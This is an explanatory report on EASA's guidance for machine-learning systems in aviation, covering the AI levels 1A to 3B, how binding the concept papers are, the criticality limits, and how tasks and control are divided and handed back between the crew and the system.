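# EASA guidance on human–AI teaming and the sharing of authority with machine-learning systems

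## What EASA has published and how binding it is

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) drafts the European Union's technical rules for civil aviation and certifies the design of aircraft and their equipment. Since 2021 it has published guidance on systems that contain machine-learning models, which are programs whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. Such a model might steer an aircraft along a taxiway, manage its speed in a descent or suggest a radio frequency to the pilot. Part of the guidance covers human–AI teaming, or how the people who operate such a system divide tasks and decisions with it.

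At some point a person has to take over from the learned function, for example because the weather has drifted from the conditions in the training data, a sensor has failed, or the pilot wants the aircraft to do something else. The company that designs the system (the "applicant", because it applies to EASA for approval) must decide in advance what triggers the takeover and how much warning the crew gets, and then persuade EASA that the arrangement works. How much guidance EASA's texts give on when and how control should pass back depends first on which text applies and how binding it is. This is still unsettled because, as of October 2026, there are two finished concept papers, a third in draft and a set of draft specifications, but neither EASA nor the European Commission has adopted a general rule on AI in aviation.

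### Objectives and building blocks

EASA writes its expectations as numbered objectives, each stating what the applicant should achieve. Under many of them, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", its provisional description of how an applicant could meet the objective.

Under Objective CO-04 of EASA's second concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (generally known as Issue 02), for example, the applicant should document a concept of operations. This is an account of how people will use the system and which tasks fall to the end user (the pilot, controller or other person who operates it). According to the means of compliance, it should cover the end users and their goals, operational scenarios from the end user's side, the operating conditions, and any risks already identified. A note adds that the scenarios should include degraded modes, in which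 the system does not perform as expected. Somebody must still do the task when the system degrades, so the applicant has to consider who will take over long before any trial with crews.

EASA groups the objectives into four "building blocks". The first is the trustworthiness analysis, in which the applicant describes the application and assesses its safety, information security and ethical aspects. EASA wants this analysis done in full for every application. The depth of the other three blocks depends on the system's classification and how critical it is to safety.

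AI assurance covers how the model is built. Engineers of conventional airborne software work from requirements down to code and check each step against the one above. That method does not work for a machine-learning model, because its parameters come from training. EASA instead uses "learning assurance", a set of planned actions to show, with adequate confidence, that the developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model is robust and performs on unseen data. The same block also covers explanations for engineers and accident investigators, and the recording of data in service.

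Most of the material on sharing authority is in the block called human factors for AI, which covers the explanations given to end users during operation, teaming arrangements, the interface, and the handling of errors and failures. The last block, safety risk mitigation, starts from EASA's admission that applicants may not always be able to open the "AI black box" far enough to satisfy every objective on assurance and human factors. The applicant may then need to address the remaining risk by other means.

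A takeover involves more than one of these blocks. The alert and the display fall under human factors, but the system's ability to detect when it should hand over control depends on how well the applicant has described and verified the model's limits, which falls under assurance.

### Operational domain and operational design domain

EASA describes those limits in two layers. The operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions, including weather and geography, in which the designers intend the whole system to work. EASA notes that the aviation industry has always recorded operating conditions, though less formally than machine learning requires. The operational design domain (ODD) is a more detailed set of conditions for the machine-learning part of the system. EASA calls this part the AI/ML constituent, and it consists of the model and the conventional processing immediately before and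 after it.

For a function that uses a camera to find the runway during an approach, the OD might specify daytime approaches to paved runways, with visibility of at least five kilometres and no more than moderate rain. That would be enough for a pilot, but an engineer choosing training images would need more detail. The ODD would add the height and direction of the sun, the contrast between the runway and the ground around it, water on the lens, worn markings, and the distances and angles from which the camera views the runway. EASA also expects the applicant to capture dependencies between conditions, so the minimum visibility might be higher at dusk than at noon.

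The ODD guides the selection, collection and preparation of the training data, and gives the applicant a reference for checking incoming data once the system is in service. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, calls it crucial because the developer's whole argument for learning assurance depends on it. The applicant has little evidence that the model works outside the ODD, so its boundary is an obvious place to transfer control, but a pilot may not notice when the system crosses it. In the runway example, a low sun shining straight into the lens could put the approach outside the ODD even when every condition the crew would normally check looks fine.

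### The documents from 2021 to 2026

EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications*, or Issue 01, came out in December 2021. It covers only Level 1 systems, which assist a person who still makes every decision and carries out every action. The person never gives up control, so the question of returning it hardly arises. Issue 01 set up the system of objectives and the four building blocks in an earlier form. Two of those blocks, learning assurance and explainability, have since been replaced by AI assurance and human factors. EASA offered the guidance as a "Swiss Army knife" for preparing approvals until proper rules existed.

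Issue 02 followed on 6 March 2024, according to slides by David Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia (Waller, in *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*). It refined the Level 1 guidance and added Level 2, at which a system can select and carry out actions automatically while the end user oversees it and can override it at any time. Designers of Level 2 systems therefore have to work out how control returns to the user, and EASA presented the move to Level 2 as the reason for new guidance on human–AI interaction. Explainability for the end user became one part of a much larger set of human-factors guidance.

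Issue 02 does not cover Level 3 (advanced automation) or reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error in an environment. It also excludes models that keep learning in service, so the applicant has to freeze the model at the time of approval.

EASA also limits how critical the application can be. Aviation engineers assign each hardware or software item a development assurance level, from A for items whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe down to E for those with no effect on safety. For supervised learning, where the model learns from labelled examples, EASA will at first accept only applications whose AI/ML constituents contain no item at level A or B, or at the corresponding levels for air traffic software. For unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. Applicants also may not lower the level of items inside the constituent,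 as designers of conventional systems sometimes do when independent parts back each other up. EASA's reasons are that experience in service is limited and that no means of compliance exists yet for some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. EASA would therefore not currently approve much of what people imagine when they hear of AI flying an airliner, however good the takeover design.

On 10 November 2025 EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, a draft of regulatory material for public comment. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), describes detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness with associated means of compliance and guidance. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the proposal focuses on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for data-driven systems.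 It covers systems that assist people or work cooperatively with them, so it stays within the scope of Issue 02.

EASA published proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026, according to its paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific civil aviation directors (EASA, 2026). It extends the concept papers to Level 3, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit logic and stored knowledge. In its announcement, EASA (2026) described operations in which the end user may be remote or absent, and asked for comments by 12 August 2026. Issue 03 is the last concept paper planned in EASA's current AI roadmap.

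Both comment periods had closed by early autumn, but neither consultation appeared to have produced a final text. AVweb reported on 10 September 2026 that comments on the NPA had ended in March, that EASA's rulemaking system listed the proposal as awaiting responses to them, and that a second proposal was still to come. EASA's consultation page still labels the third concept paper "Proposed Issue 3". The "Comment-Response Document" on that page is the form stakeholders use to submit comments, not EASA's reply to them.

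An applicant with a Level 1 or Level 2 system works from Issue 02 and reads the NPA to see what EASA is proposing. An applicant with a Level 3 system has only a draft, which EASA may change after the consultation.

### What binds an applicant

A concept paper is not binding by itself. In Issue 02, EASA describes the objectives as a first usable set, not as definitive guidance, and says that nothing in the paper is "any warranty of fitness to obtain a final EASA approval". Meeting every objective does not entitle an applicant to a certificate. Ignoring them all breaks no rule, but it would make approval difficult, because EASA wrote the papers to show applicants what it is likely to ask for.

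The objectives can become binding when EASA applies them to a particular project. EASA normally checks a design against published certification specifications, such as CS-23 for smaller aeroplanes and CS-25 for large ones. If a design has a novel feature that the specifications did not foresee, EASA can issue a special condition, which is an additional technical requirement that the applicant must meet. EASA often handles these matters through a certification review item (CRI), a document that records a point the project needs to settle. A CRI may contain a special condition, or it may record only an interpretation or an accepted way of showing compliance, so the same sentence from Issue 02 could be a requirement in one CRI and a suggestion in another.

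EASA's *Trustworthiness of machine learning based systems* (2022), special condition SC-AI-01, is dated 19 April, four months after Issue 01. EASA justified it on the grounds that the CS-23 paragraphs on systems and equipment did not adequately cover explainability or the ethics-based assessment. EASA has since written that it is applying the first two concept papers to certification projects through special conditions.

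In air traffic control, by contrast, a service provider introduces a new system as a change to its "functional system" under Regulation (EU) 2017/373. The functional system includes procedures and people as well as equipment, and the competent authority approves the complete change. Rules from 2023 add a separate regime for certifying or declaring the equipment itself. A supplier of a machine-learning function for controllers therefore cannot assume that its own approval will include an equivalent of a CRI agreed for an aircraft, and the service provider shares responsibility for showing that the change is safe.

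The permanent rules are to come from rulemaking task RMT.0742. According to its terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the work builds on Issue 02 and has four parts:

- a general framework for AI trustworthiness in aviation
- the acceptable means of compliance and guidance material that go with it
- adaptations for the aviation domains that the EU's AI Act identifies
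- adaptations for other domains, such as aerodromes

EASA's list of texts it intends to amend has seventeen entries, including the regulations on initial airworthiness, air operations, drone operations, and the licensing of pilots and air traffic controllers. This breadth matters when a person has to take over from a system, because a design rule can require a clear alert, but only operating and licensing rules can make an airline or an air traffic provider train people to respond to it.

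NPA 2025-07 sets out the generic framework. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* explains that a second proposal will carry this framework into the regulations of the individual domains. Press reports have called the first proposal draft regulations, which slightly overstates its legal status. EASA issues specifications, means of compliance and guidance, while the Commission adopts the binding regulations under the main aviation statute. Acceptable means of compliance are one way to satisfy a rule, and an applicant can propose another. Under the present plan, the general specifications would come before the domain rules that oblige anyone to use them. Waller shows this consolidation phase running to 2027.

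### How the AI Act reaches aviation

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies across sectors. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk systems, including risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. The Act affects civil aviation indirectly, by amending the Basic Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, which gives EASA its tasks. The amendment, in Article 108, obliges the Commission to take the Section 2 requirements into account when it adopts detailed aviation rules on AI systems that are safety components.

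The maker of a machine-learning function for the cockpit therefore waits for an aviation version of Section 2, instead of applying Section 2 directly as the maker of a recruitment tool would. NPA 2025-07 is EASA's first attempt at an aviation version. EASA presents it as a response to Section 2 for the domains that Article 108 names, and as a framework it could later extend to other domains.

In 2026 the EU changed the AI Act's dates through the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Mondaq's *Commission Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-risk AI Systems* (2026) gives the new deadline for AI in products under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I as 2 August 2028. The Basic Regulation is in Annex I, but in the part where the Act leaves the substance to sectoral law, so the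 new date probably changes little for an aviation applicant. The Act's requirements will apply to that applicant when the aviation rules that incorporate them apply. The delay doesn't suspend any part of ordinary safety certification, including a special condition that EASA has already imposed. The Commission drafted the Omnibus to amend the Basic Regulation as well as the AI Act, so anyone relying on Article 108 should read it alongside the current consolidated Basic Regulation.

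### The industry standard and the first certifications

Aviation authorities tend to recognise standards that industry committees produce rather than write every technical detail themselves. For machine learning, the committee is a joint group made up of WG-114 of EUROCAE, the European body for aviation electronics standards, and G-34 of SAE International, its American partner. Their planned process standard is ED-324/ARP6983. EASA wrote in Issue 02 that it would complete its means of compliance based partly on this group's progress, and Waller still showed the group among EASA's partners in November 2025. EASA's September 2026 overview of its AI work does not mention the standard. An applicant that plans to rely on it should first confirm which edition exists and whether EASA accepts it for the project.

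The first certifications have taken longer than EASA's staff expected. In October 2024 Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said the framework made it possible to certify a Level 1 system in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). The likely first candidates were runway-overrun warning systems, followed by traffic detection (Dubois, *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*). A June 2026 brief, CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, cites Soudain on several certification projects, updates to special conditions for CS-25, and a traffic detection system "potentially certified early in 2026". Neither EASA's conference paper of September 2026 nor AVweb's report from EASA's AI conference that month mentions a completed certificate.

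Even certifying one of these systems would provide little evidence about takeovers, because a pilot using an overrun warning or a traffic display keeps flying throughout. Issue 02 has two cases that come closer to a real transfer of control. One is an auto-taxi system, which EASA studied with Boeing under an innovation partnership contract, and the other is Proxima, a virtual example of a pilot working with an AI teammate. EASA describes its use cases as demonstrators and says it has only partially applied the guidance to them.

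## Classifying a system by how much authority it takes

An applicant needs to give its system an AI level before it can tell which of EASA's objectives apply. Under Objective CL-01 of Issue 02, it chooses one of six levels, from 1A to 3B, and justifies the choice. A level 1A system only improves what the pilot or controller sees, while a level 3B system operates with nobody involved. The level depends on which parts of the work the machine does and how much authority the end user keeps over it.

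### From functions to levels

EASA takes its division of the work from a model that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000. They described human information processing in four stages and proposed that designers can automate an equivalent of each. A system that helps a pilot land acquires information when its camera registers the runway, and analyses information when it works out how far the aircraft has drifted from the centreline. Decision-making is choosing between alternatives, such as landing or going around (breaking off the approach and climbing away). Action implementation is carrying out the choice, for example by advancing the throttles.

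In the original model, each function can have its own degree of automation, from low to high. HARVIS, a later research project, distinguished between a system that supports a person in doing something and a system that does it automatically. EASA kept that distinction and then split the automatic functions according to the end user's authority, which it defines as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval from the other member". This gives four kinds of operation:

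- In directed operation, the end user can monitor the system's tasks, cross-check every decision and intervene in every action.
- In supervised operation, the end user can still monitor the tasks and intervene in every action, but the system takes some decisions and actions in relative independence. Both sides maintain a shared picture of the situation.
- In safeguarded operation, the end user oversees the system and can override selected decisions and actions when safety or security requires it, after an alert.
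- In non-supervised operation there is no end user, so nobody can override anything.

Combining the functions with the kinds of operation produces the six levels.

| Level | Name | What the system does | End user's authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | Supports the acquisition and analysis of information | Full |
| 1B | Human assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A | Human–AI cooperation | Directed decisions and automatic actions | Full |
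| 2B | Human–AI collaboration | Supervised automatic decisions and actions | Partial |
| 3A | Safeguarded advanced automation | Safeguarded automatic decisions and actions | Limited, upon alerting |
| 3B | Non-supervised advanced automation | Non-supervised automatic decisions and actions | Not applicable |

"Full" covers a wide range here, from a pilot who flies by hand with the help of a better traffic display (1A) to a pilot who watches the machine fly (2A).

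### The boundary tests and four examples

EASA's easiest example is an application that listens to air traffic control, recognises a radio frequency and suggests it to the pilot, who checks it before tuning the radio. EASA classifies this application as 1B. It goes beyond 1A because the pilot chooses between alternatives, even if these are only to accept or amend the entry, but it falls short of 2A because the radio is not tuned until the pilot has decided.

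A 1B system supports decisions, while a 2A system makes decisions or takes actions automatically. EASA's example of 2A is a system that decides whether to continue or go around when the aircraft reaches decision height, the point where the crew must choose between the two, and then carries out that decision. The pilot can overrule it. A system can also be 2A if the pilot makes the decision and the system then carries out a course of action automatically. EASA's example is an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach by setting items such as the flaps and landing gear.

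EASA allows the radio application to enter the frequency into the avionics once the pilot accepts it, so the pilot decides and the machine acts, as with the approach assistant. EASA still classifies this version as 1B, although it says the version needs a different level of assessment. EASA notes that automatic action is possible at Level 1 and doesn't affect the level, but says just above that note that at 1B only the end user implements the action. The practical difference between the two examples is probably how much happens after the pilot accepts. A radio entry is finished at once, whereas an approach configuration is a series of steps that someone has to watch. EASA doesn't state that test, so an applicant with a system in between should follow its general instruction to assume the higher level in case of doubt.

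Unlike a 2A system, a 2B system can take over some authority for decisions, share situation awareness with the end user, and readjust task allocation in real time. EASA gives the example of a virtual co-pilot for an aircraft with a reduced crew, and develops it further in the Proxima use case. In that scenario, a single pilot is descending towards Frankfurt when the automated flight control system fails and the autopilot disconnects. The pilot flies the rest of the approach by hand. Proxima monitors the aircraft and the pilot's condition and, depending on what it detects, may start a conversation, act on aircraft systems or talk to air traffic control.

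Proxima's tasks include configuring the aircraft automatically, even extending the landing gear. The approach assistant does much the same job, so the task alone doesn't determine a system's level. The approach assistant's job is fixed in advance and helps the pilot reach the pilot's own goal. Proxima shares goals with the pilot, makes some decisions itself and can change who does what during the flight.

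Levels 2B and 3A differ in when the end user can step in. At Level 2, the user must be able to intervene in every decision or action, while at 3A the user can override the system only where safety requires it. EASA's example of 3A is an operator who supervises a fleet of drones and ends the flight of one drone after an alert. Because the size of the fleet limits how closely the operator can watch, they don't follow each drone continuously, and most of what the drones do gets no human check at the time. If the same operator watched one drone closely and could correct each of its actions, the system would probably be Level 2.

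The same tests apply in air traffic control. EASA classifies a tool that analyses aircraft climb profiles for possible conflicts as 1A, an improved final approach sequence as 1B, and conflict detection and resolution as 2A, like the approach assistant.

### One level for the whole system

The applicant classifies the system by the high-level tasks it shares with the end user. EASA warns against dividing it into smaller functions, because some of those run unsupervised and would make the classification too high. In Boeing's experimental auto-taxi system, for instance, a laser sensor detects obstacles without the crew confirming each one. That function might seem non-supervised on its own, but the crew supervises the taxiing, so the applicant should classify the taxiing. The classification excludes tasks that only the human performs and tasks performed by systems without machine learning.

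If several levels apply, the system is classified at the highest one, based on its full capability. A tool for spacing arriving aircraft may mostly gather and prepare data, which is level 1A, but if it also supports the controller's decisions, it is level 1B.

The auto-taxi use case in the same document conflicts with this rule. The system receives a taxi clearance by radio, reads it back to ground control, plans a route and drives the aircraft along it. The crew confirms the route and can override the system at any point except the readback, which is sent without separate human approval. The document accepts that the automatic readback takes some authority away from the crew and so fits the description of 2B. But it classifies the system as 2A, on the grounds that a system should have the level it "most closely aligns with", even if it has one or a few features of a higher level.

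The "closest level" argument is sensible for the auto-taxi system, which does not need to negotiate tasks with the crew, but it is hard to reconcile with "the highest level met". The use case is only a demonstrator, and it describes classification as something the applicant and regulator discuss case by case. An applicant who wants to rely on the argument should settle it with EASA early, because the stated rule points to the higher level.

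EASA's AI level is also static. It is used to determine how much guidance the applicant must satisfy during development, so it does not change with the mode of automation in flight. Ordinary automation scales can track such changes, as when an autopilot follows a descent path and then disconnects after a failure.

If the auto-taxi system meets an obstacle it can't deal with, stops the aircraft and returns the steering to the captain, it is still Level 2A even though the captain taxis by hand from then on. The applicant therefore can't claim a lower level for the manual part of the operation, and the Level 2A objectives cover the handover as well as the automatic taxiing. The level doesn't indicate who is steering at a given moment or what would make the system hand over control. For Level 3A, EASA says the end user may revert to full or partial authority, depending on the concept of operations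 and on events. The level stays the same when authority returns to a person, and it's up to the applicant to specify when that happens.

Proxima, a virtual co-pilot, is hard to classify because it is meant to detect when its pilot is incapacitated. Level 2 requires that a human can override the system, but in a single-pilot aircraft nobody on board could then do so. If Proxima were designed to fly on and land by itself, the rule about full capability would seem to make it a Level 3 system from the day the applicant classifies it. EASA classifies it as Level 2B and doesn't describe what it would do after the pilot is incapacitated.

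### How much the power to override is worth

A pilot's "full authority" over an automatic action means little without time to use it. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 700 feet a minute and the system decides at 200 feet to continue the landing. At that rate, the pilot would have about 17 seconds before reaching the ground to notice the decision, judge that it was wrong and begin a go-around with enough height left to complete it. The pilot keeps the formal right to overrule the system throughout, but for much of that time it may be too late to use it.

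EASA's definition of directed operation includes a capability to cross-check and intervene but sets no minimum time for doing so. Objective HF-04, on cross-checks, addresses timing more directly. EASA expects a Level 2A system to give feedback early enough for the end user to double-check or veto a decision, and the design to allow "timely" intervention given how critical the action is. It gives no figure for "timely", which is reasonable in guidance that covers everything from taxiing to air traffic control, but the applicant then has to supply one.

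A strict assessor could argue that a crew without time to use its veto has no real ability to intervene, so the system isn't 2A. It couldn't be 2B either, because that level also requires the ability to intervene in every action. That leaves Level 3, for which EASA has only draft guidance. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to argue that the crew has enough time. The most useful evidence would be reaction times measured in realistic trials, compared with the time available to intervene.

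At Level 2B, the system has some authority, yet the end user must be able to intervene in everything it does. The two are compatible if authority means that the system can act without asking first. For example, a virtual co-pilot could change a radio frequency without the pilot's permission, and the pilot could change it back.

This reading works for 2B but causes problems for 2A. EASA's example of 2A includes a system that decides at decision height whether to land. The system doesn't wait for approval, so by the definition it has authority, although the table gives full authority to the pilot. The difference between "directed" and "supervised" operation is a better guide. In directed operation the user can cross-check every decision, whereas the definition of supervised operation requires only that the user can intervene in every action.

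Some decisions produce no action. If a virtual co-pilot decides that a sensor reading is false and ignores it, the pilot sees nothing to override. The pilot would also see nothing if it decided to keep a task that it should have handed back. EASA's text on the boundary with 3A doesn't help much, because it requires the ability to intervene in every decision "and/or" action. An applicant for a 2B system would do well to list the decisions that have no visible effect and say how the pilot would learn of each one.

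Pilots keep the same responsibility even when they have less authority. EASA says that at Level 2 the end user remains accountable throughout the operation, as in current practice. A pilot working with a 2B system could therefore be accountable for a decision that the system made without the pilot's approval.

### Changes in the later texts

EASA's later documents add a Level 0 below Level 1. EASA's September 2026 conference paper uses it for systems that acquire and analyse information automatically, with no direct interaction with an end user and no link to decision-making. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters of proposed Issue 03, the two levels differ only in whether the system has contact with an end user. Since nobody operates a Level 0 system, there is no control to return.

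The conference paper attributes the four levels to EASA's AI roadmap, but Issue 02 says the roadmap has three. An applicant who refers to "the roadmap levels" should also state which document they mean.

The meaning of "teaming" has also changed. In Issue 02, human–AI teaming refers to all of Level 2. EASA described Level 2 as "cooperation and collaboration" when it announced proposed Issue 03, even in summarising Issue 02. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft uses "human-AI teaming" as another name for collaboration, and so only for Level 2B. A company that calls its 2A product a teaming system is correct under Issue 02, but a reader of the new draft would take it for a 2B system.

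There still appears to be a tension at Level 2. According to the blog, the human keeps full control and can override the system at any moment, but the system also gradually receives partial authority.

EASA's notice for NPA 2025-07 mentions no change to the classification.

### Which objectives apply

In chapter D of Issue 02, EASA sets out which objectives apply at each level. Some apply from 1A upwards, while others start at 1B, 2A or 2B. A higher level adds objectives and removes none, so a dispute over a single radio readback matters to the applicant.

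EASA expects a Level 1A system to leave the end user's work unchanged, so existing human-factors rules are enough. For large aeroplanes, the main rule is CS 25.1302, which covers flight deck design and crew error. In air traffic control, EASA finds no existing requirements across the domain to which human-factors requirements for AI could be attached, so it refers suppliers to methods from the European air traffic research programme SESAR and the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol.

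From Level 1B upwards, the applicant must identify what explanations the end user needs. Level 2A adds guidance on roles and on dividing tasks between the human and the machine. Most of the demanding guidance starts at Level 2B, where EASA expects a system to share its assessment of the situation, diagnose abnormal events, argue for alternatives and accept changes to the task allocation. If EASA applied its highest-level rule strictly to the auto-taxi system, Boeing would have to address objectives written for systems that debate strategy with the pilot.

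The level also affects which regulations have to change. For Levels 1A, 1B and 2A, EASA anticipates no impact on the certification framework, although it may need to revise some operating rules. For 2B, it expects to issue new general guidance, revise at least the rules on operational procedures and aircrew, and possibly change the certification specifications. Those changes belong to the second rulemaking proposal, which Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* described as planned for 2026.

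In 2024, EASA thought the technology of the time might be enough for Levels 1 and 2A, but that Level 2B would probably need breakthroughs in communication and reasoning. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so its judgement about communication may be out of date. However, EASA was judging only capability, and a more capable model doesn't by itself satisfy the assurance objectives.

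### Limits on criticality

The other scale in chapter D is the assurance level, which reflects how critical the system is. The assurance level determines whether the applicant must meet each objective with independence (someone other than the developer checks the work), must meet it but does not need that check, or may choose whether to meet it. EASA describes the AI level as "rather independent" of criticality. A 1A display that makes no decisions could still be safety-critical if pilots depend on it, and a 2B assistant could handle only minor tasks.

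EASA's initial exclusion of the most critical applications therefore applies regardless of AI level. Aircraft items have a development assurance level (DAL), and air traffic software has two scales, SWAL and AL. The table shows these scales side by side, as EASA does in chapter D, and adds what EASA will accept at first.

| DAL | SWAL | AL | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
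| A | 1 | 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
| B | – | 2 | Excluded | Excluded |
| C | 2 | 3 | Accepted for DAL C, excluded for SWAL 2 and AL 3 | Excluded |
| – | 3 | 4 | Accepted | Excluded |
| D | 4 | 5 | Accepted | Accepted |

In the third row, EASA places DAL C alongside SWAL 2 and AL 3 but excludes only the two air traffic levels, SWAL 2 and AL 3. A supplier to air traffic control therefore faces a stricter limit than an aircraft manufacturer with a function in the same row. EASA's stated reasons for the exclusion don't explain this difference. It could be deliberate or a drafting error, so a supplier near the limit should ask EASA.

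Classifying a system at a lower AI level does not avoid the limit. If a failed handover could contribute to a catastrophe, the machine-learning part is likely to need development assurance level A or B, whether the system is classified as 2A or 2B.

Proposed Issue 03 may loosen this. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA proposes to give credit for a "net safety benefit", which could lower the required assurance level by one step for a system that demonstrably makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or take the level below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would judge each case.

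A one-step reduction could allow supervised learning in a level B function, since level C permits it. That depends on whether EASA applies the exclusion before or after the reduction, and on whether the final text keeps the exclusion. Level A functions would probably remain excluded either way. EASA's notice for NPA 2025-07 doesn't mention any relaxation, so until EASA adopts something new, an applicant should plan on the limits in Issue 02 and get any exception for its project in writing.

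## Allocating tasks between the crew and the system

An applicant can't say how control returns to the crew until it has said which tasks the crew gave up. Early in Issue 02, EASA asks applicants to identify these tasks. Doing so helps them determine the AI level, assess safety, design the interface and decide what training data to collect.

### End users, roles and the system boundary

Under Objective CO-01, the applicant lists the end users and gives each one's role, responsibilities and expected expertise, including any assumptions about training. The applicant also states whether each user cooperates with the system (Level 2A), collaborates with it (Level 2B) or does not team with it at all. This can differ between users of the same system. For example, a virtual co-pilot could collaborate with the pilot but have no teaming relationship with the mechanic who maintains it.

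The assumptions about expertise matter most when the system stops working. An applicant might assume, for example, that captains are well practised at taxiing by hand. That may be true when the system enters service but less true five years later, if the system has done most of the taxiing since.

Under Objective CO-02, the applicant should identify the goals and high-level tasks that each user pursues together with the system. The applicant has to do this before it can classify the system.

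The applicant then defines the system's boundary under Objective CO-03. An airborne system is a combination of items, so it excludes the pilot, but air traffic control's functional system includes the controller. If a supplier moves a task from the controller to a learned function, the service provider therefore has to assess the controller's new procedure as part of the same change.

### Goals, tasks and the descent example

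EASA defines a goal as a predefined higher-level purpose that the human and the system work towards. A high-level task is a cluster of tasks that contributes to a goal, and a task is a "discrete and complete activity" within that cluster.

EASA's guidance gives the example of a Level 2B system that helps a pilot descend. The goal is to manage the flight profile, and the high-level task is to descend the aircraft. The system is responsible for speed and operates the throttle and airbrakes. The pilot is responsible for the aircraft's attitude (its pitch and bank) and trim, and does not interfere with the throttles.

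The pilot and the system can each hold several tasks, but they can never hold the same task at once. EASA doesn't explain the rule, but the reasons are easy to guess. If both controlled the throttle, they could cancel out each other's inputs, or the pilot could leave it alone, believing the system was handling it.

Tasks assigned separately to the pilot and the system can still affect each other in flight. If the pilot lowers the nose, the aircraft speeds up, and the system has to reduce thrust and extend the airbrakes. Once the throttle is at idle and the airbrakes are fully out, only the pilot can slow the aircraft, by raising the nose. The system can no longer do its task without the pilot's help, even though nothing has failed. An applicant should look for such points, because the pilot needs a warning before the system reaches them.

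The example is also hard to reconcile with the pilot's right to intervene, which every Level 2 system must preserve. The two are compatible if intervening transfers the task to the pilot, so that when the pilot pushes the throttle forward, the system stops controlling it. The applicant still has to decide how much control to transfer. If the pilot takes over the throttle but the system keeps the airbrakes, the pilot could be adding power while the system holds the airbrakes out. Handing over the whole speed task would probably be safer.

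Another limit of EASA's rule is that it forbids a task from having two owners but allows it to have none. If a system releases the throttle and the pilot takes a few seconds to notice, the system has complied with the rule even though nobody was managing the speed during that time.

### Allocation schemes and allocation patterns

In EASA's terms, the allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that either the user or the system may hold. The allocation pattern, which can change, is the set that the system holds at a particular moment.

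EASA illustrates task allocation schemes and patterns with a system that manages altitude. The system's scheme includes moving the horizontal control surfaces, extending and retracting the flaps, setting a reference altitude, engaging the autopilot and setting thrust. In one pattern within that scheme, for cruise, the system might only monitor and manage speed. In another, for the initial climb, it might control the flaps, ailerons, thrust, attitude and speed.

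The example is less precise than an applicant's own document should be. EASA limits the scheme to functions that affect altitude, but the climb pattern includes the ailerons, which mainly roll the aircraft and are not in the scheme's list. This isn't strictly a contradiction, because the list ends in "etc." In a real application, though, if a task appeared in a pattern but not in the scheme, nobody would have agreed to give it to the system.

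The allocation scheme is fixed at both 2A and 2B. At 2A the applicant also fixes the pattern in advance, whereas at 2B the pattern can change during operation. This difference follows from the capabilities EASA expects of each system. A 2A system does not need to share an understanding of the situation with the user, and communication is not a central capability, so the two have no good way to agree on a new division of work in flight. A 2B system must be able to share that understanding and communicate with the user, which allows them to agree on a new division.

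EASA does not say whether the task allocation in a 2A system can differ between climb and cruise. The allocation still seems to be "predefined" if the applicant sets the change in advance and the crew knows when it will happen. An applicant that relies on this reading should confirm it with EASA, since an allocation that changes during operation is one of the characteristics of 2B.

If each of ten tasks can go to either the pilot or the system, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible dynamic patterns. Under Objective HF-01, EASA expects the applicant to ensure that the system has the right data for every possible pattern, and has had it for long enough to form an accurate picture. No crew could learn 1,024 patterns or practise switching between them. A designer would do better to permit only a few, perhaps by grouping tasks that belong together, such as the throttle and airbrakes.

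### The concept of operations and its degraded modes

The applicant records all of this in the concept of operations that Objective CO-04 requires. The applicant divides the high-level tasks into as many subtasks as necessary and describes how users will interact with the system given that division.

The objective calls for the allocation pattern, while its means of compliance calls for the allocation scheme. This distinction matters little for a 2A system with a single division of tasks. For a 2B system, one pattern describes the division of tasks at only one moment, and the scheme alone doesn't show which combinations the designer intends. The applicant should document both, along with the permitted changes between patterns, because control passes between the crew and the system during those changes.

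EASA does not prescribe a method for dividing tasks between the crew and the system. SafeTeam's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023), the product of a research project on digital assistants in aviation, describes one for designers without a background in human factors. It uses hierarchical task analysis, which breaks a goal into tasks and subtasks. The designer examines the existing system and its tasks, allocates functions to the human and the machine, and then assesses the risks of the proposed design. Starting with the existing work reveals small jobs that people do without thinking of them as tasks, such as noticing that a controller sounds rushed.

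The scenarios must include degraded modes, but EASA doesn't list which failures to cover. It defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event in a given context and aims to fulfil a task. By that definition, "the system disconnects and alerts the pilot" is incomplete, because it ends before anyone has finished the task.

Suppose the system in the descent example loses its reliable airspeed reading while the aircraft is in cloud and under an air traffic control speed restriction. The system stops managing speed and the pilot takes over. To complete the scenario, the applicant has to go beyond "pilot takes over" and state whether the airbrakes stay where they are or retract, what the pilot uses to judge speed, and who tells the controller that the aircraft may not be able to keep to the restriction.

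### Changing the allocation in flight

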